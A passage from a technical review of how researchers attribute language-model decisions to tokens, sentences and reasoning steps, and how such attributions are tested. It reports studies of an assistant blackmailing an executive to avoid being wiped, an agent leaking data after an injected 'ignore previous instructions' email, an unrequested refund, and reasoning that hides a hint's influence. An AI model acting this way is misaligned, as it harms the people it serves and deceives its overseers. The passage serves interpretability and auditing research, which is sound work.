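In the complete prompt, B's high price pushes the model towards A, as it should. The price's Shapley value is close to zero because most of the prompts in the average have much of their text replaced by underscores, and a price means little without that text. The last column is a better guide to whether price affected this choice, and changing the price is a better test still. Raising A's price by 150 dollars lowered the log-odds of "A" by 3.25.

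The share of credit given to the prices and times also depends on how the text is divided. For Qwen 3.8 27B, their median share was 19.1% when the text was split into 49 pieces. It was 40.8% when the text was split into ten spans, with each value grouped with the words around it, and 64.7% when the four values were separate pieces and everything else was pooled into one.

A sentence can also have a large effect while receiving a small share of the credit. Adding "You are a consumer" to the prompt lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, a fall of about 2.1 in log-odds, yet the sentence received about 1% of the credit. The added sentence worked mainly by changing how the model responded to the other words.

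Mohammadi uses the term "token noise" for cases where a model's answer depends on tokens that don't change the options. Adding four invisible characters raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, which reversed its preferred answer. Adding "only" before the lower price had the same effect in the original wording. But across 1,024 equivalent wordings, "only" raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. An attribution map of one prompt would have assigned to "only" an effect that depends on the whole sentence. Higher-stakes decisions can be just as sensitive. Mohammadi cites an experiment in which most language models reversed a moral decision when the question was reworded.

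*Shapley in Context* (2026) is more favourable. It finds that Shapley values for financial text satisfy properties that experts in the field would expect, and lists the amount of computation required as a notable limitation. These properties govern how the method divides credit, but they don't make a prompt with many words removed a sensible comparison. They can also fail when the model's output is random, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP*. If two runs on the same text give different answers, a word with no influence can get a nonzero score by chance. Mohammadi avoids this by reading the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers.

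### Causes that aren't in any word

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests four language models as recruiters choosing between two résumés. All four picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first.

The advantage of being listed second does not come from any word in either résumé. An attribution method that satisfies completeness still has to divide the whole preference among the words, so it would credit that advantage to a candidate's degree or work experience. Swapping the résumés and asking the model again exposes the problem.

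An employer may care more about how a model generally scores candidates than about any one decision. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) varies the attributes of candidates and fits a regression to the model's scores. Candidates whose skills were a distant substitute for the required ones lost 0.7 points on average, and those with a close substitute lost 0.3. The effects were mostly additive, which makes the regression weights easier to interpret than token scores. But the weights are averages, so a particular applicant may have lost points for another reason.

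Attribution is also difficult in models that grade other models' work, because a rating can depend on much earlier layers than those where it first becomes readable. *Beyond Scores* (2026) examines Themis, a 32-layer judge model that rates summaries from one to five. When the researchers read predictions out of its intermediate layers, the five ratings had almost no probability until about layer 22, where their probability rose steeply. But the attention heads that changed the rating when disabled were concentrated in layers 10 and 11.

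### Tool calls and other actions

The decision to call a tool can come close to the ideal case for contrastive attribution. When Qwen3 calls a tool, the first token it generates is a special marker, so the choice takes place at a known position. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compares prompts in which changing only the verb, from one that requests execution to one that requests analysis, stops the tool call. The researchers averaged the resulting differences in the network's internal state to get a single direction. Adding it to the analysis prompts restored the tool call, and subtracting it from the execution prompts suppressed the call.

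Longer tasks are harder to explain because an agent's action can depend on instructions, memories, tool results and its own earlier steps. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, replay the history one component at a time and record how much each addition raises the log-probability of the action $a$:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1}).$$

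In one case, an assistant instructed to be frugal recommended a 1,000-dollar chair. The biggest gain came from an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid off. Within that message, the sentence with the biggest gain was about earning 800 dollars with the laptop. In another case, the method traced a leak of private data to an email that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

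The gain depends on the order of events. If two messages carry the same information, the earlier one gets most of the credit. To score a sentence $s$ inside an important component, Qian and colleagues add the loss from removing it to a measure of how well it supports the action by itself. With $C$ for the history up to that point, the sum simplifies:

$$\big[\log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)\big] + \big[\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C)\big] = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s).$$

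A sentence therefore scores high if the action is likely given that sentence alone and unlikely given everything else. Two sentences that make the action likely only in combination would both score low.

In tests on eight constructed cases with Llama-3.1-70B, the top sentence was, 94% of the time, one that all five human annotators had marked, compared with 81% for removal alone. Eight cases are too few to rank methods. The test measures agreement with people's expectations, so it shows that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful.

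Neither score specifies an alternative action. Qian and colleagues describe an agent that issued a refund when a customer had only asked about a late parcel, and they trace this to a memory of highly rated refunds. Comparing "issue a refund" with "report the parcel's status" would fit the complaint better, because the customer's message makes both more likely. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) also objects to searching for one "primary" cause. An auditor may want to know which policy allowed the refund or where the amount came from, and the answers can be in different parts of the history.

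### When the verdict only reports a decision

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studies models that judge whether the evidence on a claim supports it, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. On 150 claims labelled as having conflicting evidence, four current models still chose "supports" or "refutes" in 21% to 48% of cases.

The obvious contrast is between the chosen verdict and "conflicting". Xu examined the verdict token's probability in one of the models, gpt-oss-120b, and found a median of 1.000 over 279 responses. In the 57 cases where the model wrongly took a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens. The required format puts the reasoning before the verdict, so the reasoning had already reached a verdict before the model produced the verdict token. Attribution of that token would mostly lead back to the reasoning.

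The evidence a model writes down doesn't show why it chose one option over another either. Xu had the models list the evidence for and against each claim before judging it. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly took a side in 27 cases, and in 18 of them it had listed opposing evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of its 33 cases.

Some decisions may be largely settled before the reasoning starts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the internal states of two reasoning models just before they began to write. The probe predicted whether the models would call a tool, scoring above 0.90 in all four settings, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With reasoning switched on, pushing the internal state towards or away from a call changed 11% to 79% of decisions at the strongest push. In one case, the only available tool set the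 volume, and the model correctly replied that it couldn't play the song the user asked for. After the push, it wrote a justification for setting the volume to 100 and made that call.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer. The answer changed in only 32% of queries, and almost never when the task was to select a tool. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. A model can also settle on a wrong answer early and keep it. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), in 34% of its errors, a model that answers questions about images had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning.

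A forced answer shows what the model would reply if it stopped there, which isn't quite the same as a decision. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the point after which the model's preference among the possible answers stays stable. That point can only be identified afterwards, and it depends on how long a preference has to last to count as stable. Datta, Zhao and colleagues saw about three brief reversals per response on multiple-choice and numerical questions.

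Probes can mislead too. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) probed Qwen3.5-4B just before its reasoning mentioned a wrong option. One probe identified the upcoming option 97% of the time, but a second identified the final answer only 22% of the time, compared with 19% by chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting the next word. In Qwen3-8B, with different questions and a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the upcoming option, so the Qwen3.5-4B result doesn't rule out early decisions.

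### Decisions without a deciding token

A decision can also depend on several pieces of evidence without any one of them determining it. Suppose a model starts with log-odds of −1 for hiring a candidate, and four facts in the application each add 0.6. The total is 1.4, so the model recommends hiring. Removing any one fact leaves 0.8 and the same recommendation. Reversing the recommendation requires removing three.

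The correct map gives all four facts equal scores. If we instead look for the point where the model's preference switched, we find the second fact, which raises the log-odds from −0.4 to 0.2. But a different fact would be second if the application listed them in another order. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle errors that accumulate this way, and suggest contrasting whole phrases or steps instead of tokens.

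A contrastive map explains only one run, and a model that samples its words may choose differently on the next. The choice can vary even without sampling. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b on two hosting services with identical prompts, always taking the most likely token, and the verdicts differed on 62 of 279 claims. No token in the prompt can explain those differences, because both services received the same prompts.

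## Does scoring whole reasoning steps work better than scoring tokens?

When a decision depends on evidence that builds up over many sentences, no single token determines it, so some researchers score whole sentences or reasoning steps instead. In the merger example, the model wrote "The document expects the merger in spring, so April is a reasonable date." Deleting only "April" makes the sentence ungrammatical, but the text stays readable if the whole sentence is deleted.

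Larger units also make compute-intensive methods more practical. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) studied 20 reasoning traces that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For a trace of that length, generating 100 new continuations from every sentence takes about 14,400 in total, compared with about 421,000 from every token.

### What each intervention asks

| Intervention | Text after the step | Causal question |
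|---|---|---|
| Delete or corrupt one step | Stays fixed, or the analyst cuts it off | How likely is the original answer without this step, or with an error in it? |
| Delete many random sets of steps and fit a simple model | Stays fixed | How much does this step add on average, when others may be missing too? |
| Resample from the step | The model writes it again | How would the answer change if the model had written something else here? |

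In the merger example, deletion measures how much less likely "in April" becomes when the sentence about April is removed. Resampling shows whether the model would still settle on April. The results can differ because the model may go back to "spring" and write a similar sentence again. Tracing methods such as CAGE and FlashTrace keep the text fixed, so they can't detect this rewriting either.

### Deleting one step at a time

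AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, deletes each unit of the prompt and the reasoning in turn, usually a sentence or a step. After each deletion it runs the model once on the remaining text and records the average log-probability per token of every later step. One run shows the effect on all later steps, so the number of runs grows with the number of steps, not with the number of pairs. AttriCoT then fits a linear model for each step $y_t$:

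$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log p(y_t \mid \text{remaining text}) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{i<t}\beta_{i,t}\,m_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and $\beta_{i,t}$ is its importance for step $t$. If the data include only single deletions and the weights aren't penalized, the fit is exact and each $\beta_{i,t}$ is just the removal score. The linear model can improve on removal scores only if the data include deletions of several units at once. Wei and colleagues added deletions of pairs, which doubled the computation but improved the results very little.

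A deletion test checked the rankings by removing up to 20% of the earlier units and measuring how far a step's log-probability fell. A larger area under the curve therefore means a better ranking. The table gives results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Method | DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, single deletions | 231.0 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT with added pairs | 232.4 | 168.0 |
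| Blocking attention to a sentence | 195.6 | 161.3 |
| Best result from asking a model to rank the steps | 135.8 | 72.1 |

Across four models and five datasets, single deletions beat attention blocking in 19 of 20 comparisons, and the exception was a near tie. But the test deletes units and measures log-probability, which is also how AttriCoT computes its scores. Attention blocking measures the change in the whole distribution over next tokens, which is slightly different from what the test measures. The poor results for prompting are more informative, because they suggest that a model given every step can still rank the steps badly.

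The scores also show when a model uses the prompt. The average score of prompt sentences relative to earlier output is high at the start of a trace, then falls, and rises again in the second half. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model is returning to the problem to check its answer, but they have not yet tested this.

### Fitting a model to many deletions

Deleting parts of a text one at a time misses redundancy. In the contract with two clauses that each forbid subletting, deleting either one alone changes nothing. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies LIME's approach to whole sentences. It deletes random sets of sentences, so that each sentence is missing about half the time, and fits a linear model to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the original response. This quantity suits a linear model better than $p$ because it has no upper or lower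 limit. A LASSO penalty pushes most of the model's weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

With the same 0-or-1 target as before, a linear fit gives each clause a weight of 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. Like Shapley values, the weights don't distinguish this case from one in which both conditions are necessary.

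Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite for documents supplied to a model, but it also works on reasoning steps. In *What Really Counts?*, Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025) applied it to the steps that a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B-Instruct, wrote for maths problems in several languages, and used Inseq to score the tokens. They found that the scores gave too much weight to the final reasoning step, particularly when the answer was wrong.

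So absorption can affect step scores as well as token scores. A high score for the last step may correctly reflect its direct influence, but it does little to help someone find a mistake made five steps earlier.

### Corrupting a step

An analyst can also keep a step and put an error in it, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this, cut off all later steps, and look at the margin $M$ between the logit of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. Their measure, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), is the percentage of the margin that disappears:

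$$\mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \cdot \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{|M_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

A fall in the margin from 8 to 2 gives a score of 75. A negative score means that the error made the model more confident in the right answer. To make models comparable, Ye, Wong and colleagues first divide each margin by the typical spread of the model's logits, but this constant cancels in the ratio, so it doesn't affect the score.

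| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 96.7 | 96.1 | 61.5 |
| Logic puzzles with invented words | 20.6 | 84.3 | −52.5 |

All three models got at least 99% of the answers right on both tasks, so accuracy doesn't show how much a model relies on the steps. Ye, Wong and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning on the logic puzzles is a rationalisation after the fact.

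The design makes that hard to establish. As they acknowledge, a low score can mean that the model ignores the step or that the earlier steps were already enough. A high score is also ambiguous, because the corrupted trace contains an error and is missing every later step, often including the one that states the result. Cutting the trace at the same place without adding an error would separate the effect of the error from the effect of the missing steps.

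They also report that steps have little or negative effect after a "reasoning horizon", the step where corruption does the most damage, which they place at 70 to 85% of the trace. In their table, the horizon falls within that range for only three of nine combinations of model and task. For two others, it is the last step, so no steps follow it.

### Are many steps only decorative?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step decorative if changing it hardly affects the answer. They make small changes to the numbers in a step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability of the model's original final answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If $\Delta_{\text{intact}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{altered}}$ are the effects of changing the step in each case, the True-Thinking Score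 is

$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big).$$

Suppose one reasoning step checks an earlier calculation by repeating it. If the earlier steps are intact, changing the check lowers the answer's probability only from 0.90 to 0.88. If the earlier steps are altered, changing the check lowers it from 0.60 to 0.20. The check's score is the average of the two drops, $(0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21$. The first comparison alone would make the check look useless.

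Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models on maths problems and called a step decorative if it scored 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative and influential steps alternated within the same trace.

The model largely kept its accuracy when it answered without the lowest-scored half of the steps, but quickly lost accuracy when the highest-scored steps were removed. The ranking therefore helps identify which steps the answer needs, but it doesn't show that the model could have written the remaining steps without the ones removed. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on its own shortened traces, and it kept its accuracy of 88% on MATH. They report a 66% reduction in tokens, but the published counts fall from 732 to 488, which is a 33% reduction.

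"Decorative" is too strong a word for some of these steps. A plan written early in a trace may not make the final answer more likely until the model has carried it out, so forcing an immediate answer gives the plan a low score. The test that changes numbers can't assess a plan that contains none. And if the model corrects the false number, it will give the same answer as if it had never used the step, so a step it checked can be scored as unused.

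Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) present contrary evidence in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They used controlled arithmetic problems, such as finding A when A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and trained probes to read the variables' values from the model's internal states. The models computed the intermediate and final answers while writing the chain, and had not derived the answer when they finished reading the problem. Kudo and colleagues conclude that such chains faithfully reflect the computation.

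These findings are compatible. A model may need to write a chain to solve a problem and still include many steps that repeat or check what it already has. Short arithmetic chains leave little room for such steps, but a long solution to a competition problem can contain many. The arithmetic result also doesn't carry over to tool calls, where probes could often predict the decision before the reasoning began. A model may be able to choose a tool in a single pass through the network but need more than one pass to work out a sum with several dependent parts.

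### Letting the model write the rest again

Bogdan and colleagues avoid forced answers by resampling. They chose ten MATH problems that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 25 to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. At every sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence $T$ in its place. They then compared the distributions of final answers, using only those replacements that differed from the original in meaning:

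$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \not\approx S)\,\big\|\,p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If there are two possible answers, and the right one has a probability of 0.9 with the sentence and 0.5 without it, the sentence's importance is 0.51. The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence made the right answer more or less likely.

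One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits and the other four digits need four each. The model reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20, and its chance of finishing with the right answer declines over the next few sentences. In sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal first, which sharply raises that chance. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 doesn't reveal this increase, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

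The same pattern appeared across the 20 traces. Calculations looked most important with forced answers, but plans and expressions of doubt looked most important with resampling. Calculations often follow automatically once the model has chosen a plan, so rewriting them rarely changes its final answer.

Resampling also corrects the excess credit given to final steps. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a "no" in 99% of cases but had very little causal effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. For one résumé, the sentence "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance of a "yes" by 4.9 percentage points. For another, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered that chance by 5.9 points.

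This correction can give an essential step a low score. If the model writes a necessary calculation almost every time, resampling produces few different replacements, and these may lead back to the same calculation a sentence later.

### Deleted steps come back

Macar and colleagues measured how often deleted content returns. In their test scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to have the assistant wiped. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and kept resampling until a given sentence's meaning stopped reappearing.

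Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the outcome. Plans were harder to remove and affected the outcome more. Macar and colleagues take this as evidence, though not proof, that the stated wish to survive did not drive the blackmail.

The result for plans is partly built into the method, which measures the effect of a plan to threaten the executive by comparing the original trace with traces in which nothing similar ever appears. A trace with no such plan will seldom end in a threat, whatever effect the original sentence had. This problem doesn't affect the low scores for self-preservation.

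Researchers also tested whether models treat an analyst's edits like their own sentences, by inserting doubts, ethical concerns and alternatives into reasoning traces heading for blackmail. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces changed the blackmail rate little on average. Sentences the model generated at that point changed it much more, in some cases by 100%, and had a clearer effect on the next few words of reasoning.

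| Inserted sentence had no immediate effect | Blackmail | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 9.2% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| Generated by the model at that point | 11.4% | 32.3% |

In maths, the models ignored handwritten sentences least often, so the size of the bias depends on the task. A small effect from an artificial edit doesn't prove that that kind of thought is unimportant. Part of the difference in the blackmail scenario may come from the content of the sentences rather than who wrote them. The handwritten insertions were general, like "But wait, is this really the right approach?", whereas a generated one might address the specific plan before it.

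An intervention can also push the network into a state it would never normally reach. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects, but the correlation is too low for either method to replace the other.

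### Influence spread over many steps

Some influences build up so gradually that no single step scores highly. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and picked 40 reasoning traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first few sentences of each trace, and let the model continue.

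The model gave the hinted answer more often as it was given more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, and no one sentence was responsible for it. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the traces when the prompt contained a hint. Supplying increasingly long parts of the trace reveals this kind of influence, which ranking sentences by importance would miss.

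### How much of the score is noise?

Resampling assumes that pasting the first part of a trace back into a model restores the state the model was in when it wrote that part. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) shows that this isn't quite true. Software processes pasted text in larger batches than text it generates token by token, which changes the order of additions inside the network and therefore the rounding errors.

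Matteson measured how single tokens affected a model's success on school maths problems. He chose tokens where the model had nearly picked something else, generated several continuations from the original token and from the alternative, and subtracted one success rate from the other. He did this twice from the same stored internal state, then again from pasted text.

In the main experiment, repeating the measurement from the stored state changed the sign of 15.1% of the estimates, counting changes to or from zero. Pasting the text changed the sign of 33.8%. Across six set-ups, repeating from the stored state changed the sign of 9 to 23% of the estimates, and pasting the text added 14 to 28 percentage points. These rates exclude tokens for which every run gave zero.

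Most changes were to or from zero, and few were from positive to negative. With four continuations per option, as in the main experiment, a single different outcome moves the estimate by 0.25. The errors roughly cancel out on average, so conclusions about whole groups of tokens are fairly safe, but a list of the most critical tokens is unreliable. In the main experiment, the lists from stored state and pasted text had an overlap of 0.68 (1 means identical), compared with 0.84 for an exact repeat. When Matteson switched to software that always adds numbers in the same order, every difference disappeared.

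The study covers only tokens at which the model was close to undecided, so it doesn't give an error rate for sentences. Methods that use 100 continuations per sentence should suffer less from such flips, but the difference between two success rates near 50% still has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Every résumé-sentence effect mentioned above is smaller than that. Macar and colleagues could estimate these effects only by grouping similar sentences from hundreds of traces. The grouped results describe how the model usually reasons about a résumé, but not what decided one candidate's case.

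### The gain comes mostly from rewriting

Deleting whole sentences avoids broken grammar and takes far fewer runs than deleting tokens, but it otherwise has much the same weaknesses. It still handles redundancy poorly and gives too much credit to the last statement of the result. Resampling makes a bigger difference because the model can respond to the intervention. This would also be true at the token level, and using larger units mainly reduces the number of runs enough to make resampling practical.

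Resampling also provides a better baseline. The analyst compares a sentence with others the model might have written in its place, so they don't need a mask or zero vector. This works only for text the model writes. To measure the effect of a prompt word such as "spring", the analyst still has to decide what to replace it with.

As in the example of Ana's 12 dollars, scoring a larger unit also hides which of its parts mattered. If "She has twelve years' experience, so she is too senior for this role" gets a high score, an employer can test whether the number mattered by changing it in the résumé, keeping the rest the same, and having the model reason again.

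## How are token scores tested, and what may be concluded from them?

Changing one number in a résumé tests one claim about one decision, but someone choosing an attribution method needs to know whether its scores are generally right. There is no list of correct scores to check them against. Comparing methods can't show which scores are right either, because the methods can disagree. In a film review that Bastings and colleagues gave to a BERT classifier, "eastwood" got the highest score of any word from the gradient norm, the lowest from gradient × input and LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients (IG).

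### Do the scores depend on what the model learned?

If a score explains a trained model, it should change when we destroy what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this in image classifiers in two ways. The first test replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down. The second trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its heat maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

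Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model.

IG and gradient × input were in between. The correlation between their old and new signed scores dropped to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began, but the outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of the network had been randomised. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so the shape of the input remains visible whatever the gradient is. A developer who looked only at the shading could mistake a random network's map for a trained one's.

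Neither passing nor failing a sanity check is conclusive. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that some methods failed because the comparison ignored the signs of their scores or because of the task chosen. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

### The same checks on text

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) reports similar checks on four BERT-type models and four datasets. Each trained classifier was compared with an "untrained" one, and with a second trained classifier that started from different random values but agreed with the first on the label for most texts. The table shows the overlap between each pair's lists of the top quarter of tokens, measured as the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. Two random lists would overlap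 by about 14%.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
| IG | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

By the gradient norm, a trained model was as similar to an untrained one as to another trained one. Only SHAP clearly separated them.

The set-up explains some of this. Zafar and colleagues randomised only the classification layers at the top, so the "untrained" model still had what BERT had learned about language in pretraining. They also used only the size of the gradient scores, not their signs, and the signs changed most in the image tests.

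Every method also beat random rankings in a deletion test on the untrained models. Although Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure, an untrained network's output still depends on its input, so a faithful method should find the words that affect that output. The result does show that a good deletion score isn't evidence that the model has learned anything sensible.

Scoring units larger than tokens helps somewhat. In *More Than Words* (2021), sentence scores from SHAP were usually more robust than token scores on both checks. With IG, this held only when comparing two trained models.

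In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), removal methods reliably passed the weight check on image and tabular networks. For text, the result depends on what replaces the removed word. *Double Trouble* (2021) tested a method that replaces each word with BERT's suggestions and found that randomising the classifier's last layer had little effect on the scores. On three datasets, BERT predicted the missing word correctly about 49%, 60% and 65% of the time, and a correct prediction leaves the text unchanged.

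Some methods may also have their own biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined which word types and positions each method ranked first. These rankings differed between methods on the same model, so the model can't be their only source. But methods that define importance differently should sometimes disagree, so a difference alone doesn't show which method is wrong.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) tested how stable attention-based scores are when a transformer's weights change slightly. When random noise was added to the weights, 88% of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens swapped order in more than a tenth of comparisons. With fine-tuning, which changed the weights far less, the share was 14.5%.

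One remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomised network and report the difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this for interpretability research in general. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found that a dead salmon responded to photographs of people. In the paper's own example, a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the internal states of a BERT model with random weights. For a model that writes text, the equivalent control would keep the original response as the target and score it again with random weights.

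### Deletion tests reward methods that delete

In a deletion test, the best ranking is the one that makes the output fall fastest. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) shows that a computer can search for this ranking directly. The paper's beam search builds several explanations at once and keeps those with the best test scores.

In the golf example, a search would try both orders and return the one that deletes the city first, and no other method could score higher on the test. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone would use LIME instead of the search if the test result is the quality of the explanation. Anyone who still prefers LIME must want something from an explanation that the test doesn't measure.

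Removal methods perform the first step of this search, because the token with the highest removal score is by definition the one whose deletion lowers the target most. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) call one such method, Value Zeroing, the theoretical upper bound for deletion tests that measure probability.

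This is only guaranteed for the first deletion. The two redundant clauses about subletting each have a removal score of zero, so they rank low and are deleted late, even though together they decide the answer. Huang and Chan's deletion test weakens the advantage further because it counts changed labels. Value Zeroing had the best average over three datasets on Llama-3.1-8B, but all five gradient-based methods beat it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

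Methods that learn from deletions have a similar advantage. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses the results of deletions to learn how much weight to give each attention head. The resulting method, AT2, performs about as well as methods that need many deletions for every new text. In a practical test, dropping the parts of a long context that AT2 scored as less important improved the model's answers. This is better evidence that the scores are useful, because AT2 was not trained to predict answer quality.

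### The test feeds the model broken text

In deletion tests, as with removal scores, the probability of the answer may fall because the text is broken rather than because evidence is missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) examines this problem in tests that remove input from a model trained on complete texts. Suppose that deleting ten linking words garbles a prompt and lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.5, while deleting the one relevant name lowers it to 0.6. The test would then favour a ranking that puts the linking words first.

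The researchers behind ReAGent proposed a gentler test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, which must lie between 0 and 1. The sufficiency version, Soft-NS, is

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0},$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the model's next-token distribution moves when some words are missing, and $\Delta_0$ is how far it moves when every embedding is zero. A high result means that the words kept were nearly enough to preserve the prediction.

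Huang and Chan found that a method can do well on this test just by giving high scores to everything, because it then keeps more words. Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of words $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, scores of 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04 keep an average of 0.93 words out of three. With $\alpha = 1/2$, they become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep an average of 1.5 words, and their order stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve. The table shows the effect on long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. The two measures have different scales, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

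| Method | Words kept before correction | Original Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT, a relative of relevance propagation | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

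Random scores beat every established method before the correction and came last after it. Attention and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two.

The corrected test still only weakly separates good scores from random ones. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half the words. On a companion measure, which removes the high-scored words instead of keeping them, random scores did best of all nine methods for short film reviews with Mistral-7B.

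Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention and had the best average on that companion measure for both models. But they chose how many layers it uses by comparing several settings on the same measure, separately for each dataset and model. On Llama, the lead also depends on BoolQ, because attention, Value Zeroing and DeepLIFT all did better on average over the other four datasets.

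The correction also does not solve the problem of broken text. The words are chosen at random, but each sampled prompt still has whole embeddings set to zero, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may differ from natural ones.

### Tests with a known answer

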